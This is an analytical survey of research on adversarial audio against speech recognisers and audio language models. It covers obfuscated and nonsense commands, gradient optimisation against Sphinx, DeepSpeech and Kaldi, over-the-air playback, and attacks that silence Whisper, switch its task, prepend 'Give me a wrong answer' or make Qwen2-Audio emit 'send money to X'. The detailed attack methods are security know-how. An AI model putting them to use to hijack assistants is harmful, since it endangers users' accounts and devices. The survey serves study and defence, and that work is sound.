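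That curve contradicts a rule Abdullah and colleagues drew from their tests: a recogniser that accepts a command at one piece length will also accept it at every greater length. The rule may hold for the very short pieces they mostly used.

Ng and Lee were testing whether reversed speech makes good training material, not studying attacks, and they found that it does. Adding speech reversed in pieces of 5 and 10 milliseconds to one English training set cut word errors on normal speech from 14.5 to 9.9 per cent when the recogniser worked without a separate language model. Varying the speed of recordings, a standard technique, helped about as much. They did not test the retrained systems on reversed speech, but those systems would presumably accept more of it. Developers who train on reversed speech to improve accuracy could therefore make this attack easier.

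### Counting the successes

Abdullah and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them commercial services and five that they ran on their own computers. Ten were speech recognisers. The other two were Microsoft services that identify or verify a speaker by voice, and both still matched distorted recordings to the right person. An attacker who has a recording of the victim could therefore reverse or otherwise distort it and still pass at least some identity checks.

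Making a distorted sample took a fraction of a second, and finding one that a given recogniser accepted took a few minutes. Fewer than ten attempts were enough for commercial services, which limit or charge for queries. Where queries were unlimited, the researchers distorted each word separately and joined the versions in every combination. For example, twenty versions of "pay" and twenty of "money" make 400 versions of "pay money".

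The researchers produced about 20,000 samples that recognisers transcribed correctly. It is hard to tell from this figure how often the attack works, because they do not report how many samples they tried. All 20,000 come from eight short phrases, and joining words in every combination quickly produces thousands of closely related files.

The paper also reports a success rate of 100 per cent for every phrase, meaning that at least one sample of each phrase worked on each recogniser tested. In a smaller set of 20 samples, about 80 per cent worked for each of four phrases. That rate depends on how strongly the samples were distorted, since a set with a larger share of mildly distorted samples would score higher and be easier for people to understand.

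The choice of phrases also favoured the attack, because the researchers assumed that the attacker starts with a recording the recogniser already transcribes correctly. They tested most recognisers on "pay money", "run browser", "open the door" and "turn on the computer", but tested Sphinx on only two phrases. Intel's version of DeepSpeech could not transcribe the four commands, so they replaced them with four phrases from its training data, including "very well" and "the university". The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who can choose the words, but it leaves open how many commands would qualify.

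For the over-the-air tests, the researchers placed a loudspeaker on a conference table with a microphone one foot (30 centimetres) away and submitted the recordings to seven of the ten recognisers. They usually played only the most distorted working sample of each phrase. Any wrong or missing word counted as a failure.

| Recogniser | Samples accepted after playback |
|---|---|
| Bing | 4 of 4 |
| Google | 4 of 4 |
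| Houndify | 3 of 4 |
| IBM | 3 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 |
| Kaldi-DNN | 4 of 4 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 |

The DeepSpeech samples were chosen at random, so that row is the least affected by hand-picking. The Kaldi-DNN figure is presumably for the less distorted samples that replaced its first set. Across the five commercial services, 16 of 20 samples still worked after playback.

That is a good result for sounds that each recogniser would only just accept. The researchers repeated the Google test with an iMac as the loudspeaker, a phone as the microphone and white noise in the background, but did not report a separate count for that test.

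Even so, one foot is very close, and the test did not include a finished assistant. The researchers recorded the sound with a microphone and sent the file to the recogniser. A smart speaker would first have to detect its wake word and classify the sound as worth transcribing. When *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested both the rebuilt and the distorted commands on assistants, very few worked.

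Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test and argued from research on hearing that people would not understand their samples, so they showed experimentally only that machines recognise the commands. They also overstate their advance over earlier work. They describe Carlini and colleagues' attack as slow, dependent on full access to the system and limited to an older type of recogniser. This is true of the commands optimised for Sphinx, but Carlini and colleagues' rebuilt commands had already worked on Google's recogniser without any knowledge of its internals.

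### Nonsense syllables

Bispham and colleagues chose five commands for Google Assistant: "what's my name", "turn on light", "turn off light", "turn light red" and "turn light blue". A program swapped the opening consonants at random, a speech synthesiser read out the nonsense, and the researchers submitted the recordings in batches of 100. They stopped when they had three working nonsense versions of each command.

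These 15 successes came from about 2,000 tests. A sixth command, "who am I", had no successes. One success was "smots kai spaim", which Google Assistant transcribed as "what's my name" and answered. In most tests, the assistant either transcribed other real words, which sometimes set off a web search, or replied that it had not understood.

The transcript did not have to match the intended command exactly. Nonsense that was transcribed as "switch on the light" or "turns off the light" still worked, because the assistant accepts many wordings of the same request. That flexibility makes an assistant easier to use, but it also gives an attacker more transcripts that will work.

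An obfuscated "turn on the light" still contains those words, so a recogniser that transcribes them is right, even if a listener hears only static. "Smots kai spaim" contains no command, so a recogniser that accepts it as one is wrong, and a listener who hears gibberish is right. Progress in speech recognition could therefore have opposite effects on the two attacks. A recogniser that copes better with damaged speech should accept more obfuscated commands, while one that distinguishes phonemes better should accept fewer nonsense ones.

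Someone turning a recorded command into noise can gradually increase the distortion until the recogniser is about to fail. But changing one consonant gives a different syllable, with no obvious way to tell whether it is closer to working, so Bispham and colleagues tried syllables at random.

The audio files worked again when the researchers resubmitted them, but the four combinations of wake word and command that worked through a loudspeaker did not work reliably a second time. All four used the same one of the 15 nonsense versions of "Hey Google" that had worked as files. Three turned the light red and one switched it on. Both the synthetic voice and the route into the assistant had changed between the file and loudspeaker tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the room.

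## Commands built by optimisation against the recognisers of 2016 to 2018

An attacker who knows a recogniser's internals can start from the text of a command, without a recording, and work backwards to a sound that the recogniser will transcribe as that command. Carlini and colleagues did this to CMU Sphinx in 2016. They let any word follow any other with equal probability, which made the attack harder. With a grammar that allowed only a few commands, Sphinx would have recognised some near misses as the intended command.

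These attacks mainly used gradient descent. The program starts with some waveform, calculates which small change to the samples would most reduce a measure of error, makes that change and repeats. It may stop at a waveform that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. Carlini and colleagues found only solutions of this kind, which were good enough for their attack.

### Copying the features of real speech

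Their first attempt started from the MFCCs of a spoken command and searched for another waveform with the same ones. For a frame x and target coefficients y, the program minimised

(MFCC(x) − y)² · z

where z sets how much each of the 13 coefficients counts. Because frames overlap, the program could choose all 410 samples only in the first frame. Every later frame began with the last 250 samples of the one before, which left 160 to choose.

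The results were no better than the commands rebuilt by the query-only attack. Knowing Sphinx's exact settings saves the attacker some trial and error, but both methods aim at the coefficients of somebody saying the words at a normal pace. Both therefore probably preserve enough of the speech for listeners to use.

### Aiming at the states of the acoustic model

A recogniser has to cope with many voices, so many different sequences of MFCCs lead to the same words. To exploit this, the improved attack looked up the phonemes of the target phrase in Sphinx's dictionary and listed the beginning, middle and end of each one. These parts are called hidden Markov states, "hidden" because the recogniser has to infer them from the sound. Any sound that leads Sphinx through the right states in the right order will produce the phrase, even if it doesn't resemble anyone's voice.

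Sphinx scores each frame against a state's eight Gaussians, and each Gaussian gives its highest probability at its mean. The attacker therefore has eight ideal versions of a frame to choose from. Each is a list of 39 numbers, but only 13 of them describe the frame itself. If xᵢ stands for the 13 coefficients of frame i, the full list is

yᵢ = (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₂ − xᵢ₋₂, (xᵢ₊₃ − xᵢ₋₁) − (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₃))

The second and third parts, the rates of change, depend on frames up to three places away. The attacker often can't match a mean exactly, because that mean may require a steep rise that the earlier frames rule out.

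The program minimises the squared distance between y and the Gaussian's mean, giving less weight to the dimensions in which the Gaussian is wide. Since y is a linear function of x, this is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to scattered points, and it has an exact solution. The program solves it for each of the eight Gaussians and keeps the solution with the smallest error. This gives 13 target coefficients for the next frame and provisional values for later frames, which the program recalculates when it reaches them.

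Gradient descent then searches for 160 samples that produce those 13 coefficients. Many sets of samples would work, but the search sometimes fails to find one, so the program plans the next frame from the coefficients it actually achieved.

Working frame by frame also suits Sphinx's search, which keeps only the 100 top-ranked candidates and so would drop a phrase that ranked lower partway through, even if it would have won in the end.

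The attack also shortened the phonemes, because Carlini and colleagues reasoned that people are much more sensitive to duration than Sphinx is. A phoneme in normal speech may last a dozen frames, but Sphinx's score depends little on how long the path stays in each state. Three frames are enough in principle, one for each state, and they aimed for four.

They made the two changes together, so it isn't certain which mattered more. Cutting a phoneme from twelve frames to four is like speaking at three times the normal speed, which Adolfi and colleagues note people can partly follow. Speed alone therefore probably doesn't explain why listeners got the meaning in only one of 377 transcriptions. The freedom to choose unnatural coefficients probably mattered more.

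### "Okay google, take a picture"

This command has 17 phonemes by the usual American pronunciations, which makes 51 states. At four frames per phoneme it would take 68 frames.

Sphinx tended to omit short words. Of 15 trial versions of "okay google, take a picture", it transcribed two in full, six as "okay google take picture" and five as "okay google picture". The word "a" is a single phoneme, so four frames give it only about 40 milliseconds. Sphinx also usually omitted the "two" from "okay google, text 12345". Carlini and colleagues used these errors to decide which phonemes needed more frames, and Sphinx then recognised over 90 per cent of the phrases they generated when it received them as files.

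The version of "okay google, take a picture" made for a loudspeaker had 101 frames, about six per phoneme. The first frame has 410 samples and each of the other 100 adds 160, for a total of 16,410 samples, or just over one second of sound. At 12 frames per phoneme, the same words would last about two seconds.

### Putting the loudspeaker in the loop

The first files contained spikes that loudspeakers couldn't reproduce, so Carlini and colleagues added a penalty for large second derivatives, which measure how sharply the waveform bends. This made the sounds easier to play, but Sphinx still didn't recognise them.

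Next they tried to predict the effect of playback. They played and recorded about a minute of sound. (The paper gives this as 16 million samples, which would be nearly 17 minutes at Sphinx's sampling rate.) They then fitted new versions of the three matrices in the MFCC formula so that it would give the coefficients of the recorded sound, but this wasn't enough either.

Comparing the coefficients before and after playback suggested a better method. For the coefficients that mattered most, the correlation was 0.97, so playback changed them only slightly and the program could correct for the change. It found samples for a frame, played them, recorded the result and moved the target by the size of the error. For example, if the desired coefficient was 5 and the recording gave 4.2, the next target would be 5.8. The program did this 50 times per frame and kept the best attempt.

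The command took 32 hours to make, about 19 minutes a frame, and needed no human intervention. Carlini and colleagues then played the file 100 times from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times.

Carlini and colleagues had chosen a large, isolated room to minimise echoes and background noise. They say in the slides for their talk that the optimised commands don't tolerate background noise, whereas the rebuilt commands from the query-only attack cope with both noise and echo. The attacker therefore had to choose between a sound that worked in ordinary rooms and one that hardly anyone could understand.

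The 82 per cent is the success rate of one finished file, not the share of commands for which the method would work over the air. The corrections also compensated for one particular combination of loudspeaker, microphone and room. Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker could reuse the file on the same loudspeaker forever, but that presumably requires the room and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone to stay much the same. Although the command begins with "okay google", they built it for Sphinx, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform against Google's own recogniser.

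Even so, the experiment showed that about a second of noise played over the air can give a recogniser a complete command while people understand almost none of it.

### DeepSpeech and the loss over alignments

Sphinx was a traditional design even in 2016, and Carlini and colleagues suggested neural recognisers as the next target. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. Its recurrent neural network processes the MFCCs of 50 frames a second in order, passing information from each frame to the next. For every frame, it gives a probability to each letter, to a space and to a "blank", meaning that no letter is added.

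DeepSpeech has no phoneme states for an attacker to target. The attacker knows which letters the output should contain, but not which frame should produce each letter. Developers face the same problem in training, because their transcripts don't include the timing of each letter. They solve it with an error measure called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss.

An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame. To read it as text, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. (The two l's in "hello" therefore need a blank between them.) With three frames, and a dash for the blank, five alignments spell "hi": hhi, hii, hi-, h-i and -hi. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

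| | h | i | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The probability of an alignment is the product of its entries, so hhi has 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108. The other four have 0.144, 0.072, 0.108 and 0.054, so the total probability of "hi" is 0.486. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that total, here about 0.72, and it falls towards zero as the total approaches 1. Dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently even when there are too many alignments to list.

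In training, developers keep the sound fixed and change the network to reduce this loss. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) points out that the attack does the reverse, keeping the network fixed and changing the sound. For an original sound x, a change δ and a target text t, Carlini and Wagner minimised

‖δ‖² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

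The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and getting the correct transcript. The function dB gives the level of the loudest sample in decibels, so τ limits how loud the change may be relative to the original. The program started with a high limit, found a change that worked, lowered the limit and repeated the search until it could find no solution. Unlike the attack on Sphinx, it adjusted the whole recording at once.

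Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong sentences for each, and altered the recordings to make DeepSpeech transcribe them as those sentences. DeepSpeech returned the chosen sentence, letter for letter, in every case. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels below the original, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high. Each file took about an hour to make on a graphics card, or a few minutes when they made ten at a time.

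The CTC loss needlessly keeps strengthening letters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner wrote a second loss that stopped strengthening a letter once it was the most probable symbol in its frame, and gave extra weight to difficult letters. This lowered the average change to 38 decibels below the original. The resulting sounds reliably produced the target transcript only when the recogniser took the most probable symbol in each frame. If it compared many alignments, the transcript was often close to the target but did not match it.

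They also tried taking a single step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, a shortcut that works on image recognisers. The loss fell at first, then levelled off well above what was needed to produce the target sentence. Producing a chosen sentence took many small steps, with a new direction calculated at each one.

### Words from music and birdsong

In most of these tests the listener hears ordinary speech, with the attack hidden in it. Carlini and Wagner also started from five-second clips of classical music, which contain no words. The same method made DeepSpeech return chosen sentences. It took 20,000 steps, compared with at most 5,000 for speech, and the change averaged 20 decibels below the music.

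Carlini and Wagner call this change "slightly larger" than the one for speech. The 11-decibel difference means that its peak was about three and a half times as high, relative to the original. Making DeepSpeech return nothing for a spoken sentence was much easier, with changes more than 45 decibels below the original. This order makes sense because an attacker who starts with speech can suppress some sounds and use others, while one who starts with a cello has to create every letter.

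These clips sound like music rather than static, but the method does not depend on the music, and removing the loudness limit can only make the attacker's task easier. Someone with full access to DeepSpeech could therefore almost certainly have made it transcribe a hiss as a sentence.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues hid commands in speech, music and birdsong. They targeted Kaldi, in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of the hidden Markov states. They used the model of hearing behind MP3 compression to put the changes where louder parts of the original would mask them. The attack succeeded in up to 98 per cent of cases when Kaldi received the files directly. Music hid the changes better than speech. With a moderate limit on the changes, their measure of audible noise averaged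 5.5 decibels for speech and 3.4 for music.

When Schönherr and colleagues played the added noise by itself, no listener recognised any speech in it. But Kaldi had received the noise together with the original recording, so this result doesn't make the noise a command in its own right.

Their attack worked best at about four phonemes per second or fewer, whereas the Sphinx command fitted about 17 into one second. The comparison is rough because the recognisers differ, but an attacker who has to preserve a recording should have less room for a message than one who is free to make noise.

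### Simulating the room

Carlini and Wagner didn't get their files to work over the air, and left playback through a loudspeaker as an open question. Even a little random noise added to a file could stop the recogniser from producing the chosen transcript. They could protect a file against such noise by making the change to the audio about 10 decibels louder, or against MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder.

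Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, addressed over-the-air playback for DeepSpeech by simulating it during the optimisation. They kept their change to the audio within a band of frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones handle well, added random noise, and applied echoes sampled from 615 recordings of how different spaces respond to a short pulse. They then optimised the change to work on average across these conditions. Without any simulation, the attack failed over the air.

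"Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack" added noise to a four-second clip of a Bach cello suite to try to make DeepSpeech return "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". For each phrase, it found a version that worked in all ten plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away, and in all ten over a radio. These versions needed a lot of noise, which for "ok google" had almost as much power as the cello. A pop song needed less for every phrase, probably because some of the sung phonemes helped to form the words.

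The perfect scores overstate the files' reliability, because Yakura and Sakuma selected the files by playing them. For each combination of music and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported versions that never failed. A version that works 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 plays in a row, so a few such versions could easily pass among hundreds.

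Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *IMPERIO*, optimised commands for Kaldi without access to the target room. Their program generated box-shaped rooms with random dimensions, echo times and positions for the loudspeaker and microphone, and searched for a sound that worked in as many of them as possible. The commands worked in various real rooms, at distances of metres, and even when only reflected sound reached the microphone. Commands optimised on simulated rooms were also more robust than those optimised on measured ones. The attack removed the need to tune a command to one loudspeaker in one room, but it still required full access to Kaldi.

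### One model at a time

Making the sounds work on more than one model has been harder. Abdullah and colleagues tested separately trained copies of DeepSpeech and found that optimised sounds almost never transfer. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 sounds aimed at 11 sentences, such as "open the door". None produced its target sentence on another copy, even among the ten most likely transcripts. Starting the training from the same random numbers made no difference, because graphics cards introduce small variations of their own. A second optimisation method produced about 240,000 more sounds, and none of those transferred.

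Some sounds did transfer when the target was close to what the speaker had said. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". When they aimed at the second most likely transcript, 6.5 per cent of the low-distortion sounds and 40 per cent of the high-distortion sounds worked on another copy of the recogniser.

The higher rate matters for commands that sound like noise, because their makers have no reason to keep the distortion low. Abdullah and colleagues capped the changes in their second set of tests so that the results wouldn't sound like noise. Their study is therefore strong evidence about commands hidden in clear audio, but weaker evidence about unrestricted noise.

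*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the explanation, arguing that the sounds were overfitted to one DeepSpeech model and that a sound's robustness may matter more than the similarity between the two models. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) observes that papers on attacks against speech recognisers rarely claim that the attacks transfer.

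Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, still describe most adversarial audio as made for one model and poor at fooling others. They improved transfer across three modern recognisers by guiding the changes to the audio towards basic acoustic features that speech models share.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied private recognisers that organisations make by further training a public model, such as Whisper. Small changes to speech, computed using only the public model, raised the private versions' average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. The weaknesses may have carried over because the private versions begin with the public model's parameters, whereas Abdullah and colleagues trained each copy from scratch. Keeping a recogniser secret therefore protects it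 less if its starting point is public. But Nafez and colleagues only tried to spoil the transcript, which is much easier than making a recogniser return a chosen command.

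## Optimised noise against Whisper and audio language models

DeepSpeech assigns a letter or a blank to every frame of audio, so an attacker has to control the sound from beginning to end. Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Some tokens don't represent speech, including one that ends the transcript. An attacker who controls the first token can therefore affect everything after it, even with a sound lasting less than a second.

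### A sound that silences Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, made 0.64-second noises that stop Whisper from transcribing the speech that follows them. Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs an end-of-text marker, which is an entry in its vocabulary, like any word. Each entry has a vector w, and at every step the decoder computes a vector q from the sound and the text so far. The entry with the highest score w · q is the most probable next output. If a noise turns q far enough towards the marker's vector at the first step, the marker scores highest and Whisper stops before transcribing any words.

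Nobody can record this marker, because it has no pronunciation. The researchers instead searched for a sound a that maximised

∏ⱼ P(first piece is the end-of-text marker | a followed by xⱼ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are recordings of speech. The product is high only if the same sound works on nearly all of them. They used 2,864 recordings from audiobooks and kept every sample of a within 0.02, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The search took about half an hour on a graphics card for the smallest model and over eight hours for the largest they attacked. It requires full access to the model, but the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will say.

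A separate noise was optimised for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested on 2,939 new recordings. Across the versions, between 97.8 and 99.7 per cent of the transcripts came out empty, and the average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. A random noise in the same place had no effect. The optimised noises also produced empty transcripts for at least 92 per cent of recordings from TED talks, British television and a collection of volunteers reading aloud.

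The noise works by influencing the decoder's first step far more than the speech does. It does not work by passing for silence, since it never triggered Whisper's own check for missing speech. On the smallest multilingual model, the first output token was about 170 times as sensitive to changes in the noise as to changes in the speech when the attack succeeded, but only about half as sensitive when it failed. Most failures involved long recordings, and even then Whisper left out many of the words.

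The noises spread their energy fairly evenly across all frequencies, so Raina and colleagues expected people to hear static, but they did not run a listening test.

The effect also depends on Whisper's task. The researchers optimised the noises for transcription, then tested them on translation into English. The smallest model still produced no text for at least 94 per cent of recordings in each of four languages. The medium model produced none for only 10.5 per cent of French recordings and 50.7 per cent of German ones. The task marker is part of the text the decoder starts from, so changing it changes q before the noise has any effect.

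### Switching transcription to translation

An attacker may also want to change Whisper's task. Whoever runs Whisper sets the task marker, and an attacker who only supplies audio can't edit it. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, looked for a sound with the same effect as the translation marker. They ran Whisper in translation mode and kept its English output. They then optimised a sound to make Whisper produce that output in transcription mode, again across many recordings at once.

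They tested three strengths on French speech with the medium model:

| Length of the sound | Amplitude limit | English output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% |

The percentages are the average probability of English that a language detector assigned to the outputs. They nearly equal the share of recordings that switched to English, because almost every output was either entirely English or not English at all. A stronger sound switched more recordings but did not produce half-translated text. This is probably due to the decoder's design, since once it has written a few English words, more English becomes the most probable continuation.

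The 98.2 per cent result comes from an amplitude limit of 2.0. Samples in ordinary digital audio lie between −1 and 1, so this limit allows every normal value and more, and an ordinary file or loudspeaker would cut off anything outside that range. The best result for a sound certain to fit in a normal audio file is 62.4 per cent.

With the strongest sound, Whisper also turned German, Russian and Korean speech into English at least 95 per cent of the time, though the translations were worse than in its real translation mode. Of the translations from Russian, 167 began with the phrase "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. Raina and Gales suggest that the attack sometimes learns a sound that stands for a phrase. Whisper was apparently transcribing the noise itself as words that nobody had chosen.

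### Adding chosen words to somebody's speech

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) did this on purpose in *GhostPrefix*. They made sounds about a second long for 13 openly available speech recognisers, including six versions of Whisper, and tested two kinds of targeted attack on audio files.

The first adds a phrase to the start of the transcript and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The target is "Give me a wrong answer" followed by f(x), the normal transcript of the speech x. Including f(x) penalises any sound that changes the words after the phrase. The phrase appeared at the start of 97.6 per cent of transcripts on average, and the remaining text stayed mostly intact.

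The second attack replaces the whole transcript. The sound makes the decoder output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and then the end-of-text marker, so it stops before transcribing any of the speech. The transcript matched the target exactly for 83.9 to 99.6 per cent of recordings, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues report this attack only for models that generate text one token at a time. Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 choose a symbol for each audio frame separately, which makes it harder for a sound at the start to erase words spoken several seconds later.

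These sounds may be less like static than the silencing noises. Liu and colleagues warn that a sound optimised to add or replace words can resemble distorted speech. This is plausible because "Give me a wrong answer" has a pronunciation that the optimisation can move towards, while the end-of-text marker has none. For their over-the-air tests, they started from a phone's notification tone or a car horn and penalised changes to it, so the result is an attack disguised as an everyday sound.

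They also simulated echoes, background noise and the limits of loudspeakers during optimisation. Over the air, the added phrase appeared in 91.5 per cent of trials and the replaced transcript in 89.5 per cent. Indoors, the loudspeaker stood 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop for added phrases and 10 centimetres for replaced transcripts. In a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles an hour, success fell to between 73 and 83 per cent. The trials used few different recordings of speech. For each model and room, the 100 indoor trials of added phrases combined five sounds, two recordings and ten repetitions. A further test with five people talking freely near a laptop supports the claim that the sounds work on unfamiliar speech.

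In one demonstration, somebody asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the adversarial sound. The assistant used Whisper to transcribe the audio for a language model, which received "Give me a wrong answer" before the question and replied with Albuquerque, New Mexico. Zoom's transcript of the same conversation did not contain the added phrase. This shows only that the sound did not work on Zoom's speech recogniser, though Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation that people would not notice the phrase.

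### Noise that makes Qwen2-Audio write a command

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues optimised a complete waveform and gave it to Qwen2-Audio with no speech and no typed prompt, whereas the sounds above all precede someone's speech. The three target texts were the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" alone, the same phrase followed by a request to delete the user's calendar events, and "Hey Qwen, send money to X".

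For a waveform x, a typed prompt s (here empty) and a target text t, the attacker wants to

maximise p(t | x, s), subject to |xᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The program does this by minimising the perplexity of the target text:

L(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of pieces in the text, and each probability is conditional on the earlier pieces being correct. If a text has three pieces with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its perplexity is about 1.41. Perplexity falls to 1 when every piece has probability 1. The program takes 5,000 steps of gradient descent through the language model and the encoder, and after each step it pulls any sample beyond the limit ε back to that limit.

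This is simpler than the attack on DeepSpeech because the text isn't tied to particular frames. The language model can use the whole sound to generate each word, so in principle the noise doesn't need to contain anything like the words, in order and at the speed of speech.

Sadasivan and colleagues tried noises of two and four seconds, with ε at 0.01 and 0.1, or 1 and 10 per cent of the loudest possible sample. With the three target texts, that made 12 settings. They sampled ten outputs for each setting, and all 120 matched the target. The ten outputs differ only in the model's random sampling, so the 120 outputs probably came from only 12 noises. Since none failed, the test can't show how short or quiet such a noise could be.

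An attack succeeded in these tests if the model produced the right string of text. The model had no access to a calendar or bank account and carried out no action. Sadasivan and colleagues call this a basic scenario and acknowledge that it leaves out wake-word detection and the password checks that might protect a payment.

A less obvious gap is that the attack made the model write the command, whereas a real assistant receives commands as input. An assistant that wrote "Hey Qwen, send money to X" would send money only if another part of the system treated its output as an instruction. That could happen if Qwen2-Audio only transcribed audio for another program. If the model calls software functions itself, an attacker would have to make it write the text of the function call. The same method could target that text, but this experiment did not try it.

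### From a laptop to a phone

To test the attack over the air, Sadasivan and colleagues played four-second noises with ε set to 0.1 from the speaker of an HP Chromebook, recorded them on an iPhone 15 and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio. Noises optimised only as files never worked, so the researchers altered the noise at random during optimisation to make the final version still work after similar changes.

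They altered the noise in three ways. A time shift moves a random stretch from the start of the noise to its end. Added background noise imitates a noisy room. Frequency masking converts the sound to a spectrogram, blanks out random bands of frequencies and converts it back.

| Alterations during optimisation | Success over the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
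| Time shifts and frequency masking | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Frequency masking clearly made the difference. It probably forces the noise to spread what the model needs over many frequencies, so the attack still works when a small loudspeaker reproduces some of them badly. The benefit of added noise is less certain because each percentage comes from ten outputs, and a gap between seven and ten successes could easily be chance.

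The 100 per cent figure also comes from a narrow test, with one laptop and one phone at an unstated distance. The only phrase the paper names for a noise that worked over the air is "Hey Qwen", the shortest of the three. It is unclear whether the noise for "send money to X" also worked when played aloud.

Even so, the method is a considerable advance on the attack on Sphinx, which needed many hours of playing and re-recording in one room. Sadasivan and colleagues never used the loudspeaker during optimisation. The noise still produced "Hey Qwen" every time, even after they told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, but compressing or resampling the recorded sound stopped it in nearly all their tests.

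### Attacking the encoder alone

Optimising audio through the whole of Qwen2-Audio requires access to its language model, but companies can combine a public encoder, such as Whisper's, with a language model they keep secret. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) asked whether access to the encoder would be enough for an attack.

They had a speech synthesiser say the target sentence and recorded the encoder's output, a sequence of vectors H₁, H₂ and so on. They then looked for one change δ that would produce similar vectors when added to many different recordings x:

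minimise the average of 1 − cos(E(x + δ)ₜ, Hₜ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 0.02

E(x + δ)ₜ is the encoder's vector at position t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The average is over all positions and many recordings. If the match is good enough, the language model receives nearly the same input as it would from someone speaking the target sentence. x + δ is then effectively a metamer of that sentence at the encoder's last stage, although a listener still hears the original speech with some added noise.

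The researchers used audiobook recordings to make a separate δ for each of three sentences, then laid each δ over 1,000 utterances from each of three other datasets. One had harder audiobook recordings, one had single words lasting a second, and one had customers' banking questions in American, British and Australian English.

| Speech under the noise | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
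|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Single words | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise within the same limit never produced a target sentence, so Qwen2-Audio does not simply write such sentences whenever a recording is noisy. The wake phrase scored lowest, even though Ziv and colleagues accepted other spellings of "Qwen", such as "Quinn". Leaving out the language model also made each optimisation step 3.7 times as fast and halved the memory needed.

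As with the previous attack, Ziv and colleagues measured success by matching text. They describe "I will delete your data" as manipulation of the assistant, but they counted transcripts containing that sentence, not threats or deletions. Compared with a spoken command, an attack of this kind gives the attacker concealment but little else. If the language model would refuse a spoken request to unlock the door, it should usually refuse when the encoder's vectors imitate that request.

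The experiments did not test the larger claim that a shared encoder exposes secret language models, because they all used files and a single audio language model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that claim. It tested another attack, AudioHijack, and found it difficult to make a commercial model produce exact links when that model shared only an encoder with the model the attacker had used.

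### Noise that only spoils recognition

An attacker who wants to disrupt an assistant doesn't need a target sentence. Sadasivan and colleagues also searched for a noise that moves the encoder's vectors as far as possible from those of the clean speech:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The encoder's output for a clip contains 750 × 1,280 numbers, and the search could succeed by making very large changes to just a few of them. To prevent that, the program ignored a random half of the numbers at each step. The researchers optimised each noise on 100 four-second clips of speech and tested it on 2,000.

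| Noise added to the speech | Word errors | Outputs with unusually high perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 0.01 | 21% | 5.65% |
| Optimised, ε = 0.01 | 28% | 15.45% |
| Random, ε = 0.1 | 21% | 17.15% |
| Optimised, ε = 0.1 | 55% | 62.75% |

Word errors here are counted against the model's own transcript of the clean clip. "Unusually high" means a perplexity above that of 99 per cent of the outputs for clean speech.

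Optimisation matters a great deal at the louder limit, but at the quieter one the optimised noise raises word errors by only seven percentage points more than random noise does. Oddly, random noise causes the same 21 per cent word errors at both levels. Part of that figure may not come from misheard speech. In the published examples, Qwen2-Audio only sometimes puts "The transcript is" before its answer, and a simple word count would treat the difference as errors.

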